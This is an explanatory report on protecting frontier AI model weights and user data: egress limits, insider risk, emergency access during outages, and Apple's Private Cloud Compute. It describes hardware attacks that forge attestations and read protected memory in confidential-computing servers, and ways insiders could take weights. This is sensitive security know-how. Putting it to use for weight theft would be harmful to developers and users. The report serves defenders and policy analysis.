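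This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about egress limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they barely affect legitimate use, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm legitimate use. The first view seems right for text that a few thousand staff read, but it is much less convincing for a popular chatbot or for research that has to move large files.

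Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data out of an enclave. The enclave could return a summary of an experiment instead of the raw results, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. A powerful model inside could also write a plan for less capable models outside to carry out. This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than anything staff need to take out, and the standard requires other controls if that stops being true.

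### Secrets that leak in a conversation

An egress limit does not protect small secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), another RAND report, examines the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. A few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these insights. A five-kilobyte note would pass through a 1-megabit-per-second link in 0.04 seconds, and an engineer who remembers its contents would not need the link.

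These secrets can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A company that acquired a year of such advances could match its earlier results with roughly a third of the computing power. It would still need data, chips and skilled people to build a rival model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways in which insights can leak. The experts they consulted rated recruitment, careless talk and other human risks highly feasible for every kind of attacker, even amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing knowledge so that few people know the whole of any important insight. The report proposes five levels of protection, parallel to those for weights. The lowest two are mostly good security practice. The highest two could involve isolated buildings,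 intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

At those levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for insights than for weights. A company can put a weights file in an enclave without disrupting most of its staff, but to protect an idea it has to control whom researchers talk to and what they are told. The report does not recommend that every company accept these restrictions. A company might reasonably aim for the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its insights if it thinks its weights are the more likely target.

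Isolating weights therefore works best against an attacker who wants to use an existing model soon. It gives less protection against a rival state that has plenty of chips and wants to learn how to build its own.

### What developers have promised

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover risk management in general, not just weight security, and they assess written commitments rather than practice. More relevant here, they noted that many policies say a company "may consider" an important step, or promise to develop safeguards later without specifying them. An outsider cannot tell from such a promise which attackers the company claims it can stop.

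These documents now have some legal force. Under a California law, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

Anthropic has been more specific than most. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with safeguards that included two-person authorization for access to weights and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held them. OpenAI says it also uses multi-party authorization and restricts outbound traffic. By their own accounts, both companies have adopted some of the controls in RAND's third and fourth levels.

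Anthropic's ASL-3 standard promised less than RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 is meant to stop insiders. Anthropic's policy said that the company should be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, but it excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who have persistent access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. These are the insiders best placed to steal the weights.

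The definition led to a dispute about cloud companies. A critic argued online that data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft have access to systems that process Anthropic's weights. The policy's wording would make them sophisticated insiders, against whom Anthropic promises no protection. An Anthropic employee replied that the term had been understood to mean people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and said they did not know why the policy's wording was different. Under that reading, most executives at cloud companies count as ordinary attackers, whom Anthropic has promised to keep out. The critic answered that Anthropic was then probably breaking its promise, because some of those executives could probably get the weights.

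The employee thought Anthropic was well protected against its partners' staff, but did not know all the details of how it had checked the partners' controls. Another participant cited the protections of AWS's Nitro System, but the critic was worried about physical access to the machines, which the NCC Group review of Nitro did not cover. The literal wording supports the critic's reading of who counts as an insider. Whether an executive could steal the weights depends on controls that neither side fully described.

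When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In its risk report that month, Anthropic acknowledged a gap in its defences against sophisticated insiders, who would include an engineer recruited by a foreign government.

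### Cost, secrecy and feasibility

The most common objection to isolation is that it sacrifices too much productivity and convenience. RAND accepts that SL4 sacrifices far more of both than lower levels do. Its experts disagreed most about the controls that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture, and nobody has measured that harm at an isolated AI laboratory. A company might also fall behind its competitors if it isolated its best model and they did not.

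The SL5 task force replies that companies can put off most of this burden. They can design suitable buildings and order suitable chips now, and impose the strictest rules only when a model becomes dangerous or valuable enough. This is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty, but it works only if someone recognizes that moment at least six months in advance and the company is willing to slow down just as its model becomes most valuable.

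Governments could pay part of the cost. For *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organizations ranked partnerships between government and AI companies sixth in importance. One purpose of these partnerships would be to fund measures that no company could justify commercially. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights came eighth. Three authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI developers and could profit from several of the paper's recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper with that conflict in mind.

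Regulation could also reduce the competitive penalty, since a company loses less by accepting a restriction that its rivals must accept too, though one country's rules would not bind a competitor in another. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, looking for lessons for AI.

Isolation also makes a company more secretive. RAND's SL4 prioritizes preventing leaks over other goals and treats details of the security system as sensitive. Staff who know less about their colleagues' work are less able to warn about it, and outsiders may have to take a company's word that its controls exist. The best reply is that a company can isolate weights without hiding findings about risk. Safety researchers and outside evaluators could work inside an enclave and take out a written report, which is a tiny file compared with the weights. But the company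 would control the enclave and probably have to approve the report, so evaluators would need a firm right to publish. The reply is also weaker for algorithmic insights, because a useful report on a model's risks might reveal how the company built it.

The hardest objection to settle is that stopping a state may not be feasible. Some of RAND's experts thought its SL3 controls would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Few people outside governments know what those states can do, so published evidence cannot settle the disagreement. RAND's definition of SL5 requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop most top-priority operations. Even a system that fell short could force an attacker to spend more, take longer and risk discovery.

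In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign government. It warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A company that relies on its own government for vetting and equipment gains protection against other states, but gives that government more influence over who guards the weights.

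Isolation also makes faults harder to repair. RAND's SL5 gives security strong priority over keeping a service running. In RAND's example, engineers could diagnose a critical fault in production by connecting an outside device to the isolated network, but the rules would forbid it.

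## Whether a system can be repaired if nobody can log in

Most operators face a milder version of the choice behind RAND's ban on diagnostic devices. Google keeps an emergency route into its machines because, according to Google Cloud, engineers' usual tools might not be available in an unforeseen disaster. One fault can stop both a service and the safe proxy engineers would use to repair it. Apple allows no such route into its Private Cloud Compute servers, even during a severe outage, so its staff have to repair them from outside.

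Google worries that several tools will fail at once, while Apple worries that someone will misuse any means of access it allows. Companies rarely publish evidence about misuse of emergency access, but several have published detailed accounts of outages in which engineers could not use their tools.

### How emergency access works

Beekley and Bird (2022), in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, describe emergency access as their team's last resort, after automation, guided tools and single commands that a colleague has approved. An engineer may bypass all three only under four conditions:

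- An incident needs an immediate change.
- The tools cannot make the change, or have failed.
- The approval system has failed too.
- The engineer is someone who should have access to the system at all.

Suppose one region starts to fail and the automation does not move users' traffic elsewhere. An engineer would normally send the rerouting command to a colleague, who could approve it in about a minute. If the same fault has stopped the approval system, the engineer can use the emergency route, which Beekley and Bird say they keep so that they don't "lock the keys in the car".

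When the approval system is down, nobody can check in advance that the conditions for emergency access are met, so the main safeguard is review afterwards. Google logs and monitors each use of this access, and a team that works across the company's products asks the engineer for the reason. Google's most sensitive services still require a second approver and a reference to a current emergency. An attacker could cause an outage to create that emergency, so the approver has to examine what the engineer wants to do as well as whether the emergency is real.

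Google also audits each use to find the missing tool that made it necessary, which should make the next use less likely. After the traffic incident, for example, engineers might add a proxy command that can empty one region but not all of them. Some gaps aren't worth the work of closing. Beekley and Bird's team still replaces some credentials by hand, with a colleague's approval, because automation would save only a couple of hours a year.

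*Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in Google's book on secure and reliable systems, warns that "untested emergency practices won't work when you need them". Their team practises the emergency procedure regularly, since people get worse at things they rarely do. They recommend using the ordinary software release system in emergencies, with its limits on release speed raised, so that everyday work tests it. They also advise against special accounts for senior staff that bypass the system for cancelling credentials, because those accounts would be very attractive to attackers.

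### When the approval system fails too

Czapiński and Wolafka list a fallback for each part of Google's system that might fail. If the approval service is down, an engineer can contact the team that runs it, or give a reason and ask to act alone, a request that should alert security staff. If a system the proxy depends on has failed, the team responsible can repair it or use its emergency route. The proxy's team can also switch the proxy to an emergency mode in which, for example, it stores its audit log locally. If the proxy itself is down, engineers can request temporary membership in the groups that control the service directly.

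Each fallback gives up some protection. An attacker who controls the proxy's machine might be able to alter a log stored there, and direct membership restores the broad access that the proxy was meant to replace.

These fallbacks may still depend on systems that verify users' identities, which can also fail. For lockouts, Google has a set of SSH keys that open a shell without anyone else's approval. A separate, auditable process generates the keys, and Google stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware, so an attacker who has broken into the company's network cannot copy them from a server. Google records these sessions in full, like its other shell sessions. Google Cloud does not say how many people can fetch the keys. A company could require two people to unlock the storage for such keys, which would restore a second approver without relying on software.

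Even systems that store passwords can need physical repair. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how an announcement to all of Google's staff in September 2012 led to cascading failures in the company's internal password manager, and how recovery required a power drill.

Google also prepares for an outage that cuts its engineers off from one another. According to Joyner and colleagues, it places self-contained copies of critical services on racks in different parts of the world, so that at least some engineers can still reach each rack. They repair what they can reach and work outwards from there. But they may not know where they are needed most, and engineers in different regions may make conflicting repairs.

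### Repair by restart, replacement or new release

There are three main ways to fix a server that nobody can log in to. Operators can restart it, which clears a bad state from memory. They can take it out of service, send its work to other machines, and then reinstall its software or replace the hardware. If the software itself is at fault, developers can correct the code, sign a new release and install it everywhere.

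Reinstallation requires an exact record of what a healthy machine contains. Google keeps such a record for its own servers, although it also allows emergency access to them. Each machine calculates a fingerprint of every file, and a central service compares the fingerprints with those of the software the machine should have. Automation then repairs any difference, whether a failing disk, a bad update or an intruder caused it. Joyner and colleagues say that wiping the whole machine is simpler but more disruptive when many machines need it.

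In June 2025, OpenAI had to reinstall the software on many servers at once. A routine operating-system update had restarted the program that manages network connections on its GPU servers. That program conflicted with another networking program, and the affected servers lost the routes they used to send traffic. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests failed. Engineers began reinstalling about two and a half hours after the fault began, and the last systems recovered after more than 15 hours. OpenAI says the recovery took longer because it lacked emergency tools for restoring the network connections.

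The outage shows that operators can repair a large AI service mostly by reinstalling machines, though slowly, and that an emergency tool does not have to give anyone a shell. A small program that restores a server's last working network settings might have shortened the outage without letting anyone read prompts or weights. But someone would have had to foresee the fault, and the program would have needed a way to run on a server cut off from the network.

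The quickest way to fix a bad release is often to go back to the previous version, but that version may have a security flaw that attackers already know how to exploit. If the company forbids going back, it has to build a new release while the service is failing. Joyner and colleagues suggest compromises, such as a list of banned versions or a minimum version number that machines enforce.

### Faults that these remedies handle badly

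Some faults leave a server running and produce no error message. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers in August and September 2025. One sent requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a compiler, and its behaviour depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

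The routing error began on 5 August, and Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September. The company's privacy and security controls contributed to the delay by keeping engineers from reading the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic also blames its tests, which missed the problem. On Apple's servers, engineers would have even less information for diagnosing a fault. Users can help by choosing to report the bad answers they receive, and Anthropic says it will build better tools for investigating these reports without weakening users' privacy.

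Investigating an intrusion is also hard when nobody can log in. Restarting one of Apple's servers makes everything in its data storage unreadable, which protects users but might also destroy traces of what an intruder did. Investigators would have to rely on the logs Apple had decided in advance to send out.

The remedies also depend on the systems that deliver them, so a signed release cannot repair a server that the release system cannot reach. Restarting a very large system can take hours, as Amazon found in 2017 with S3, the AWS storage service that many other services depend on.

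AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* explains that on 28 February an authorized employee was following an established procedure to find out why S3's billing system was slow. The employee meant to remove a few servers but mistyped one input to the command, which removed many more. Two essential subsystems lost so much capacity that both needed a full restart. AWS had not fully restarted them in its larger regions for many years, during which S3 had grown enormously. S3 was back to normal a little over four hours after the command.

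The employee had not bypassed any controls, and AWS reported no difficulty reaching the machines. AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. This limit would stop the mistyped command every time, whereas a colleague reviewing it might have approved it. The S3 outage is therefore good evidence for building limits into everyday tools, but provides little evidence about emergency access.

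### Outages that disabled the repair tools

Facebook's outage in October 2021 is a much better test of emergency access. During routine maintenance, a command meant to check the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres disconnected all of them. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug prevented it from doing so. Facebook (2021) explains that its DNS servers, which translate web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines, then lost contact with the data centres. The servers were configured to treat this as a sign that their own connection was faulty, so they withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to reach them.

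Engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network, and the separate network meant for emergencies was down too. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they needed to investigate. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where its precautions against intruders slowed them down by making the sites hard to enter and the equipment hard to modify, even in person. Once engineers had restored the network, they brought services back gradually, because a sudden surge in demand could have overloaded electrical systems.

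Facebook still considers the tradeoff worthwhile, describing it as "greatly increased day-to-day security vs. a slower recovery" from a rare event. It does not say how much of the delay came from the security measures, so readers cannot check that judgment.

The main fault in the outage was in the network, so it does not show that companies need a way to log in to every machine. A sealed AI server in one of those buildings could have stayed sealed and undamaged while engineers repaired the routers. If the server's traffic was encrypted, as it is in Apple's design, an engineer with emergency access to the routers could not have read users' requests. A company can therefore keep emergency access to its network without letting anyone log in to the machines that process private data.

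OpenAI's engineers lost access for a different reason in December 2024. The company's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* traces the outage to a new monitoring program, which made thousands of machines send resource-intensive requests to the control plane, the part of a cluster that administrators use to manage everything else. Engineers found the cause within minutes, but they could not remove the program without the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond. They shrank the clusters, blocked new administrative requests and added capacity until they could get in. The last cluster recovered more than four hours after they found the cause.

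OpenAI promised to make sure that engineers could reach the control plane in any circumstances. Such access would have saved time, but someone who controls a cluster can start new programs on its machines, perhaps including one that copies weights. A safer emergency route would let engineers stop programs or return to an earlier configuration, but not start unreviewed code.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses its own security products to control staff access. Its *Code Orange* (2025) says that these systems kept staff from the tools they needed during both of the company's outages in late 2025. The November outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes, and the December outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network.

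Cloudflare later reported that only a handful of people had been able to use its emergency routes, which gave access to few tools. It built backup ways to authorize staff for 18 important services and in April 2026 held a drill with more than 200 people. Cloudflare's experience led it to broaden emergency access, the opposite of Apple's choice. Broader access should speed up repairs, but it also gives an attacker more accounts to target. The published account gives no figures for either effect.

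Automation sometimes needs a person's help to repair a system, as it did in the AWS outage of October 2025. Two copies of a program that updates DNS records interfered with each other and deleted every address for the main entry point to DynamoDB, a widely used database service, in one region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says that this left the system in an inconsistent state that only operators could fix. They identified the source in 50 minutes, repaired some of their internal tools, and then restored the records about two and a half hours after the outage began.

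A second failure followed in the software that manages the physical servers behind AWS's virtual machines. The software had so much work waiting that tasks expired before it could finish them. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies, then limited incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queue. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout.

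AWS also runs the Nitro servers, which allow no staff logins. AWS does not say in its account what kind of access the operators used in October, but the faults it describes were in management software, and repairing them did not require anyone to read customers' data. A company can block staff logins to the servers that hold customers' data and still let people improvise in the systems around them.

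### Weighing lost time against lost secrets

A service usually recovers from an outage mostly unchanged, but a leak of weights or conversations is permanent. This is the strongest reason to accept slower repairs, though it doesn't determine how much slower they should be.

A simple calculation shows what a company would need to know. Suppose emergency access shortens *n* outages a year by *h* hours each, and each hour costs *c*. Suppose it also raises the yearly chance of a theft by *p*, and the theft would cost *L*. Considering only these effects, the access is worth keeping if:

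*n* × *h* × *c* > *p* × *L*

In an invented example, a company has two outages a year, each costing $1 million an hour, and privileged access shortens each one by five hours. The access saves $10 million a year. If stolen weights would cost the company $1 billion, the access is worth keeping only if it adds less than one percentage point to the yearly chance of theft. If the loss would be $10 billion, it must add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

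Nobody has published a good estimate of *p*, and *L* is hard to express in money if a thief might use the model for attacks. If a company has already published its weights, *L* is close to zero for the weights, but users' conversations still need protection. Some outages also do lasting harm, for instance if a hospital depends on the service or the fault destroys data that has no backup.

Whether emergency access is worth the risk depends on the machine. On a router or in the DNS system, it can save many hours and need not expose any weights. It exposes much more on a server that holds readable prompts and weights, and operators can often restart or replace such a server instead. The outages described here support treating the two kinds of machine differently, since none of the companies reports that it had to read users' data or weights to restore a service that had stopped. Reading conversations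 would have helped with Anthropic's quality bugs, but that investigation took weeks, which leaves time to ask users for permission. If a company seals its servers, some faults of this kind will last longer.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Companies could start by publishing how often staff use emergency access and how often reviewers find there was no emergency. Czapiński and Wolafka already suggest that teams track the use of emergency procedures in ordinary work. Google Cloud calls temporary grants of access to its most sensitive roles "exceedingly rare" but gives no number. Beekley and Bird report that their team halved its manual access to production in a year, but that figure counts commands that a colleague approved, so it does not show how often staff used emergency access.

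The outages above lasted from 25 minutes to more than 15 hours, but their causes differed too much for these times to show which design is easier to repair. Repair times would be more useful if companies sorted them by type of fault. Companies also tend to publish long accounts only of their largest failures. If a locked server fails and automation replaces it in a minute, nobody outside the company hears about it, so published cases probably make repair without logins look harder than it usually is. Apple's 2024 paper gives no repair times.

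Drills could provide a fairer comparison. Facebook already practises by taking whole data centres offline, though before 2021 it had never simulated losing the network between them. A company could introduce the same faults into two test clusters, give engineers emergency access to only one, and time each repair. Some of the faults would need to be ones the engineers had not prepared for, because those are the main reason to keep emergency access. The test would measure the hours saved, but estimating the added risk of theft would still require records of how often attackers and dishonest staff had tried to use emergency access.

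## Whether hardware and outside inspection can replace trust in staff

A company that seals its servers has to trust the hardware and the people who write and approve the software, rather than administrators with a login. Attestation is supposed to make this reasonable by letting a phone or a key server check which software a machine is running before sending it secrets.

The check establishes only that whoever sent the attestation has a key that the chip's manufacturer certified, and that the attestation contains the fingerprint of an approved program. To conclude that a secret is safe on that machine, one must also assume that the key never left the chip, that nobody has tampered with the hardware around it, that the approved program is harmless, and that the people who certified the chip and approved the program are honest. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker can break the assumptions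 about hardware at very little cost.

### Cheap attacks on protected memory

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which extracted sensitive data from servers that use Intel's and AMD's protections. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue built WireTap, which extracted the key that an Intel processor uses for attestation (SecurityWeek, *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), from the same universities as WireTap, extends this work to newer servers.

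| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Protection broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The motherboard, and control of privileged software | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | The inside of the server | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | The inside of the server, and control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory |

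SGX protects part of a program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, which is what an AI service would usually need. Earlier research put the cost of equipment for intercepting a server's memory traffic at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues describe a version that they say hobbyists can build from second-hand parts.

The attacks exploit a trade-off in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone watching the memory can learn from repetitions. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided this, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel wanted servers to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

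Their most worrying result for AI services concerns NVIDIA's confidential computing. With a key taken from an Intel processor that still had fully trusted status, they could sign false attestations. They could also present another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own. They then ran a language model chat application with no hardware protection, and it passed the checks. Even a user who had verified the attestation would have sent private conversations to an unprotected machine.

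The manufacturers replied that such attacks were out of scope. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption offers only limited protection against someone with physical access, as it had stated in 2021. It did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but it pointed to an optional setting on newer processors that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for the later attack of the same name. AMD planned no fixes for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025).

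These replies accurately describe what the manufacturers had promised. But many customers use confidential computing to keep their data from the cloud provider, whose technicians can open the servers. The KU Leuven researchers name data-centre maintenance staff as one route to the access Battering RAM needs, and say the attack leaves no trace. Manufacturers can also sometimes do more than they promise. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates the company issued in December 2025 against a different physical attack, which it also considered out of scope.

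Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports extracting a root attestation secret from one generation of AMD server processors using software alone. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, another flaw in AMD's protection, which would let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestations.

Confidential computing still keeps out many people, such as a hacker who takes over a hypervisor from another country and cannot attach a circuit board to the server. Because TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, a cloud company can make the attack harder by ensuring that nobody who can open a server can also administer it. This separation protects only the company's own servers, though, because an attacker could buy a server with a genuine chip, extract its attestation key in private, and use the key to impersonate a protected machine.

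If a developer's key server gives the decryption key for model weights to any machine with a valid attestation, an attacker who has the encrypted file and can reach the server might get the key using a machine at home.

### Proving who holds the machine

Ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine, but not which building it is in or which company runs it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes adding that information. The organization that owns a server reads the processor's unique identifier from evidence signed by the manufacturer, then issues its own certificate for that identifier. Anyone checking the server later runs the usual attestation and compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. A match means that the organization has registered that server.

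An attacker's own server would fail this comparison even if the attacker had extracted its attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip. The organization can also revoke a certificate when it sells a server or suspects a compromise, without waiting for the manufacturer. In Sakurai's tests, the additional check took about five milliseconds.

Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one that seems meant for cloud companies. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services, which often let strangers contribute servers, are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. An AI developer could use such a list for its key server, but changes to the list would need multi-party authorization, just like changes to the list of approved programs.

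Sakurai's scheme assumes that no attacker can physically reach the organization's machines, and makes the organization responsible for ensuring this. It prevents an outsider from passing off a server at home as one of Google's, but it doesn't stop a Google technician from tampering with a real one. Customers still have to rely on the cloud company's guards, cameras and staff vetting.

### Apple's servers in Google's data centres

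Apple's 2024 design was meant to withstand attackers with physical access, a threat that Intel's and AMD's protections don't cover. Apple also built the chips and ran the data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would run some of its most demanding AI work on Google Cloud, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple therefore had to extend its promises to hardware made by companies that promise less, in buildings it doesn't control.

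Part of Apple's response is to require at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, in the software attestation for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. A root of trust is a component whose signature a checker accepts without further proof, such as the key in an Intel processor. Compromising Intel, NVIDIA or Google alone would therefore not be enough to defeat the check (InfoQ, 2026).

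Requiring two signatures applies separation of privilege to manufacturers. It works only if the checker can tell that both signatures are for the same machine, since Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation from another computer. Apple does not explain in the announcement how it connects the signatures.

Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its fleet, so it cannot change or remove old entries without leaving evidence. Apple presents the ledger as a defence against tampering in the supply chain. It could also expose a server that an attacker had bought elsewhere, because that server would not be listed, but it might not reveal that a technician had attached something to a listed server. Apple calls the ledger cryptographically verifiable but does not specify in the announcement who outside the company can read it.

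The third measure is the most relevant to TEE.fail. Apple says it does not rely solely on confidential computing to keep out someone who controls the software around the protected virtual machine. It applies its rules on inspection and staff access to all the software on the server, from the firmware to the host operating system. An attacker using a method like TEE.fail would therefore have to get past Apple's controls on the operating system as well as open the server.

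Apple also limits the damage from a successful break-in. A separate process reads each request first, the software that runs the model restarts frequently, and the keys used in attestation stay in their own protected virtual machine. These measures make theft harder, but Apple has not published a test of the whole system against an interposer.

The full protections were not in place at launch. Apple said the Google Cloud servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a summer preview, and promised an updated security guide later in the year. Until then, outsiders had a description of the intended design but no full technical account to compare with the servers.

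### The power to sign a release

Google's engineers cannot install their own software on these servers, because Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. This moves power from Google's administrators to whoever signs Apple's releases.

An administrator with a shell can read one user's conversation on one server, and perhaps delete the record afterwards. Someone who can sign a release could put a harmful program on thousands of servers, all of which would produce valid attestations. Far fewer people need to sign releases than need a shell. Code review can stop a lone engineer from getting a harmful change into a release, provided that the same engineer cannot sign software that skipped the review. Review gives no protection if the company itself decides to spy on users, or a government orders it to.

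A public log is meant to expose such a decision. Users' devices refuse to send data to a server unless its software appears in the log, so a company that wants to use a harmful release has to record it there. A simple log of this kind can use a chain of fingerprints. If *r*ₙ is the newest release and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the log so far, the new fingerprint is:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

The log's fingerprints come from a hash function, which produces a completely different result if any part of its input changes. If the company removes or alters an old release, every later fingerprint changes, and anyone who saved one of them can detect this. The company could still try to show one version of the log to a targeted user and another to everyone else. People would discover this only by comparing the fingerprints they had received.

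Outsiders can identify a release from its log entry, but they need the software itself to learn what it does. Apple has promised to publish the software within 90 days. If Apple logged a harmful release on 1 January and used it until 8 January, it could keep its promise by publishing the software on 1 April, 83 days after the last server stopped running it. Researchers would then need time to find the problem.

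The delay means the log cannot prevent a short attack. It does leave lasting evidence, because a release that Apple never published would appear as an entry with no matching software. This evidence should deter a company that depends on its reputation, and it makes it harder for a government to force the company to help in secret. It does less to deter an employee who plans to leave within 90 days, or a foreign spy who will be out of reach when someone notices.

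### Who inspects the releases

Trail of Bits published its review, *PCC*, within days of Apple's first announcement in 2024. *PCC* called the design excellent on conventional security but raised several doubts about it. Apple's later publications address some of these doubts.

| Doubt in 2024 | What Apple has published since |
|---|---|
| Apple controls the keys behind attestation | On Google Cloud, other vendors' hardware must also vouch for critical components |
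| Outsiders did not know how much code they would get | All releases in compiled form, source code for some components, and tools for testing them |
| Outsiders could not tell what the logs contain | Source code for the program that filters the logs |
| Limited logs might hide a decline in the quality of the model's answers | Neither the research release nor the June 2026 announcement covers this |
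| Apple's own chips might have leaks that other makers had fixed | Some work now runs on NVIDIA's chips |
| An attacker who controlled both servers and load balancer could fake the evidence that requests go to servers fairly | Neither publication covers this |
| Apple might also train models on these servers, which would retain users' data | The June 2026 announcement describes only inference |

The doubt about chips came from a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which Trail of Bits had made public earlier that year. The flaw could let one user of a shared GPU read a model's answers to another user. When Trail of Bits wrote its review, Apple's M2 chips were still affected, while NVIDIA's were not. The move to NVIDIA chips avoids that flaw for some requests but introduces the weaknesses of Intel's memory encryption.

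Apple has done a lot to make inspection possible. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a research environment in which anyone with a suitable Mac can download each release, run it in a virtual machine, change it and check the log for consistency. Apple pays up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes control of a server, $250,000 for a way to reach users' requests from outside the protected system, and $100,000 for a way to run software that attestation does not cover. It has also promised researchers access to live servers on Google Cloud through the same programme.

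But this arrangement does not oblige anyone to examine a particular release. The bounties reward only people who find a flaw, so a month of work that finds none earns nothing. Much of the software is available only in compiled form, which takes a long time to analyze. Inspectors also have more to read as the service grows. A 2026 contents list for Apple's security guide, captured by ConductAtlas, includes chapters on AI agents, video analysis, image generation and speech. One chapter covers an agent that keeps limited information between requests, a feature inspectors would want to compare closely with Apple's promise of stateless computation.

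The accounting firm Ernst & Young has a more regular role, examining what Apple's management asserts about controls over the system that provisions the servers. Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) contains the firm's examination for the year to the end of April 2026, and an earlier report covers the year to July 2025. These examinations give outsiders a reason to believe that Apple follows its procedures when it prepares servers, which researchers cannot check from a copy of the software. They do not cover everything a release does once it is running.

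An AI developer that wanted to protect weights from its own staff would find outside inspection harder to arrange than Apple does. Apple can publish its server software because the secret it protects is the user's data. A developer's inference program may reveal the model's architecture and the methods that make it efficient, which the company also wants to keep secret. The developer could instead show each release to a few outside evaluators and have the key server unlock the weights only for software they had countersigned. The evaluators could then block any release, but the public would have to trust them, and they would need enough time and staff to read every release.

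### Hardware that can only run the model

A more drastic proposal would remove most of the software that needs inspection. Companies already keep encryption keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that use a key on request but have no command to export it. A similar module for model weights might accept an encrypted weights file, take in text and return the model's answer, and erase itself if someone opened it. It would have no operating system, so there would be no administrator who could read its memory.

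Such a module could come closer than any current AI server to the reference monitor that Anderson's panel wanted. Because it would have only a few functions, engineers might be able to test it completely or prove mathematically that no sequence of requests releases the file. It could also resist interposers if its designers sealed the memory and processors inside the same casing.

Model weights are difficult to protect this way because they are so large. An encryption key can be 32 bytes long, while a terabyte of weights is about 30 billion times larger. The module would also have to run the model inside its casing, because sending readable weights to ordinary GPUs would defeat its purpose. It would therefore be more like a sealed AI server, or several with encrypted connections between them, than a small security device, and would need a great deal of power and cooling.

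Fixed functions also mean that developers have to replace or update the modules if a new model needs a new kind of calculation. An update mechanism would avoid replacing the hardware, but it would give power back to whoever signs the updates. Safety researchers would need functions for reading activations or fine-tuning the model, and each would add a possible way to extract information about the weights. Nobody could open a failed module to recover its contents, so the company would need an equally well-protected backup of the weights.

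The module also would not stop people from misusing the model through permitted requests or using its answers to build an imitation, so the company would still have to limit who can send requests and how much text leaves the module.

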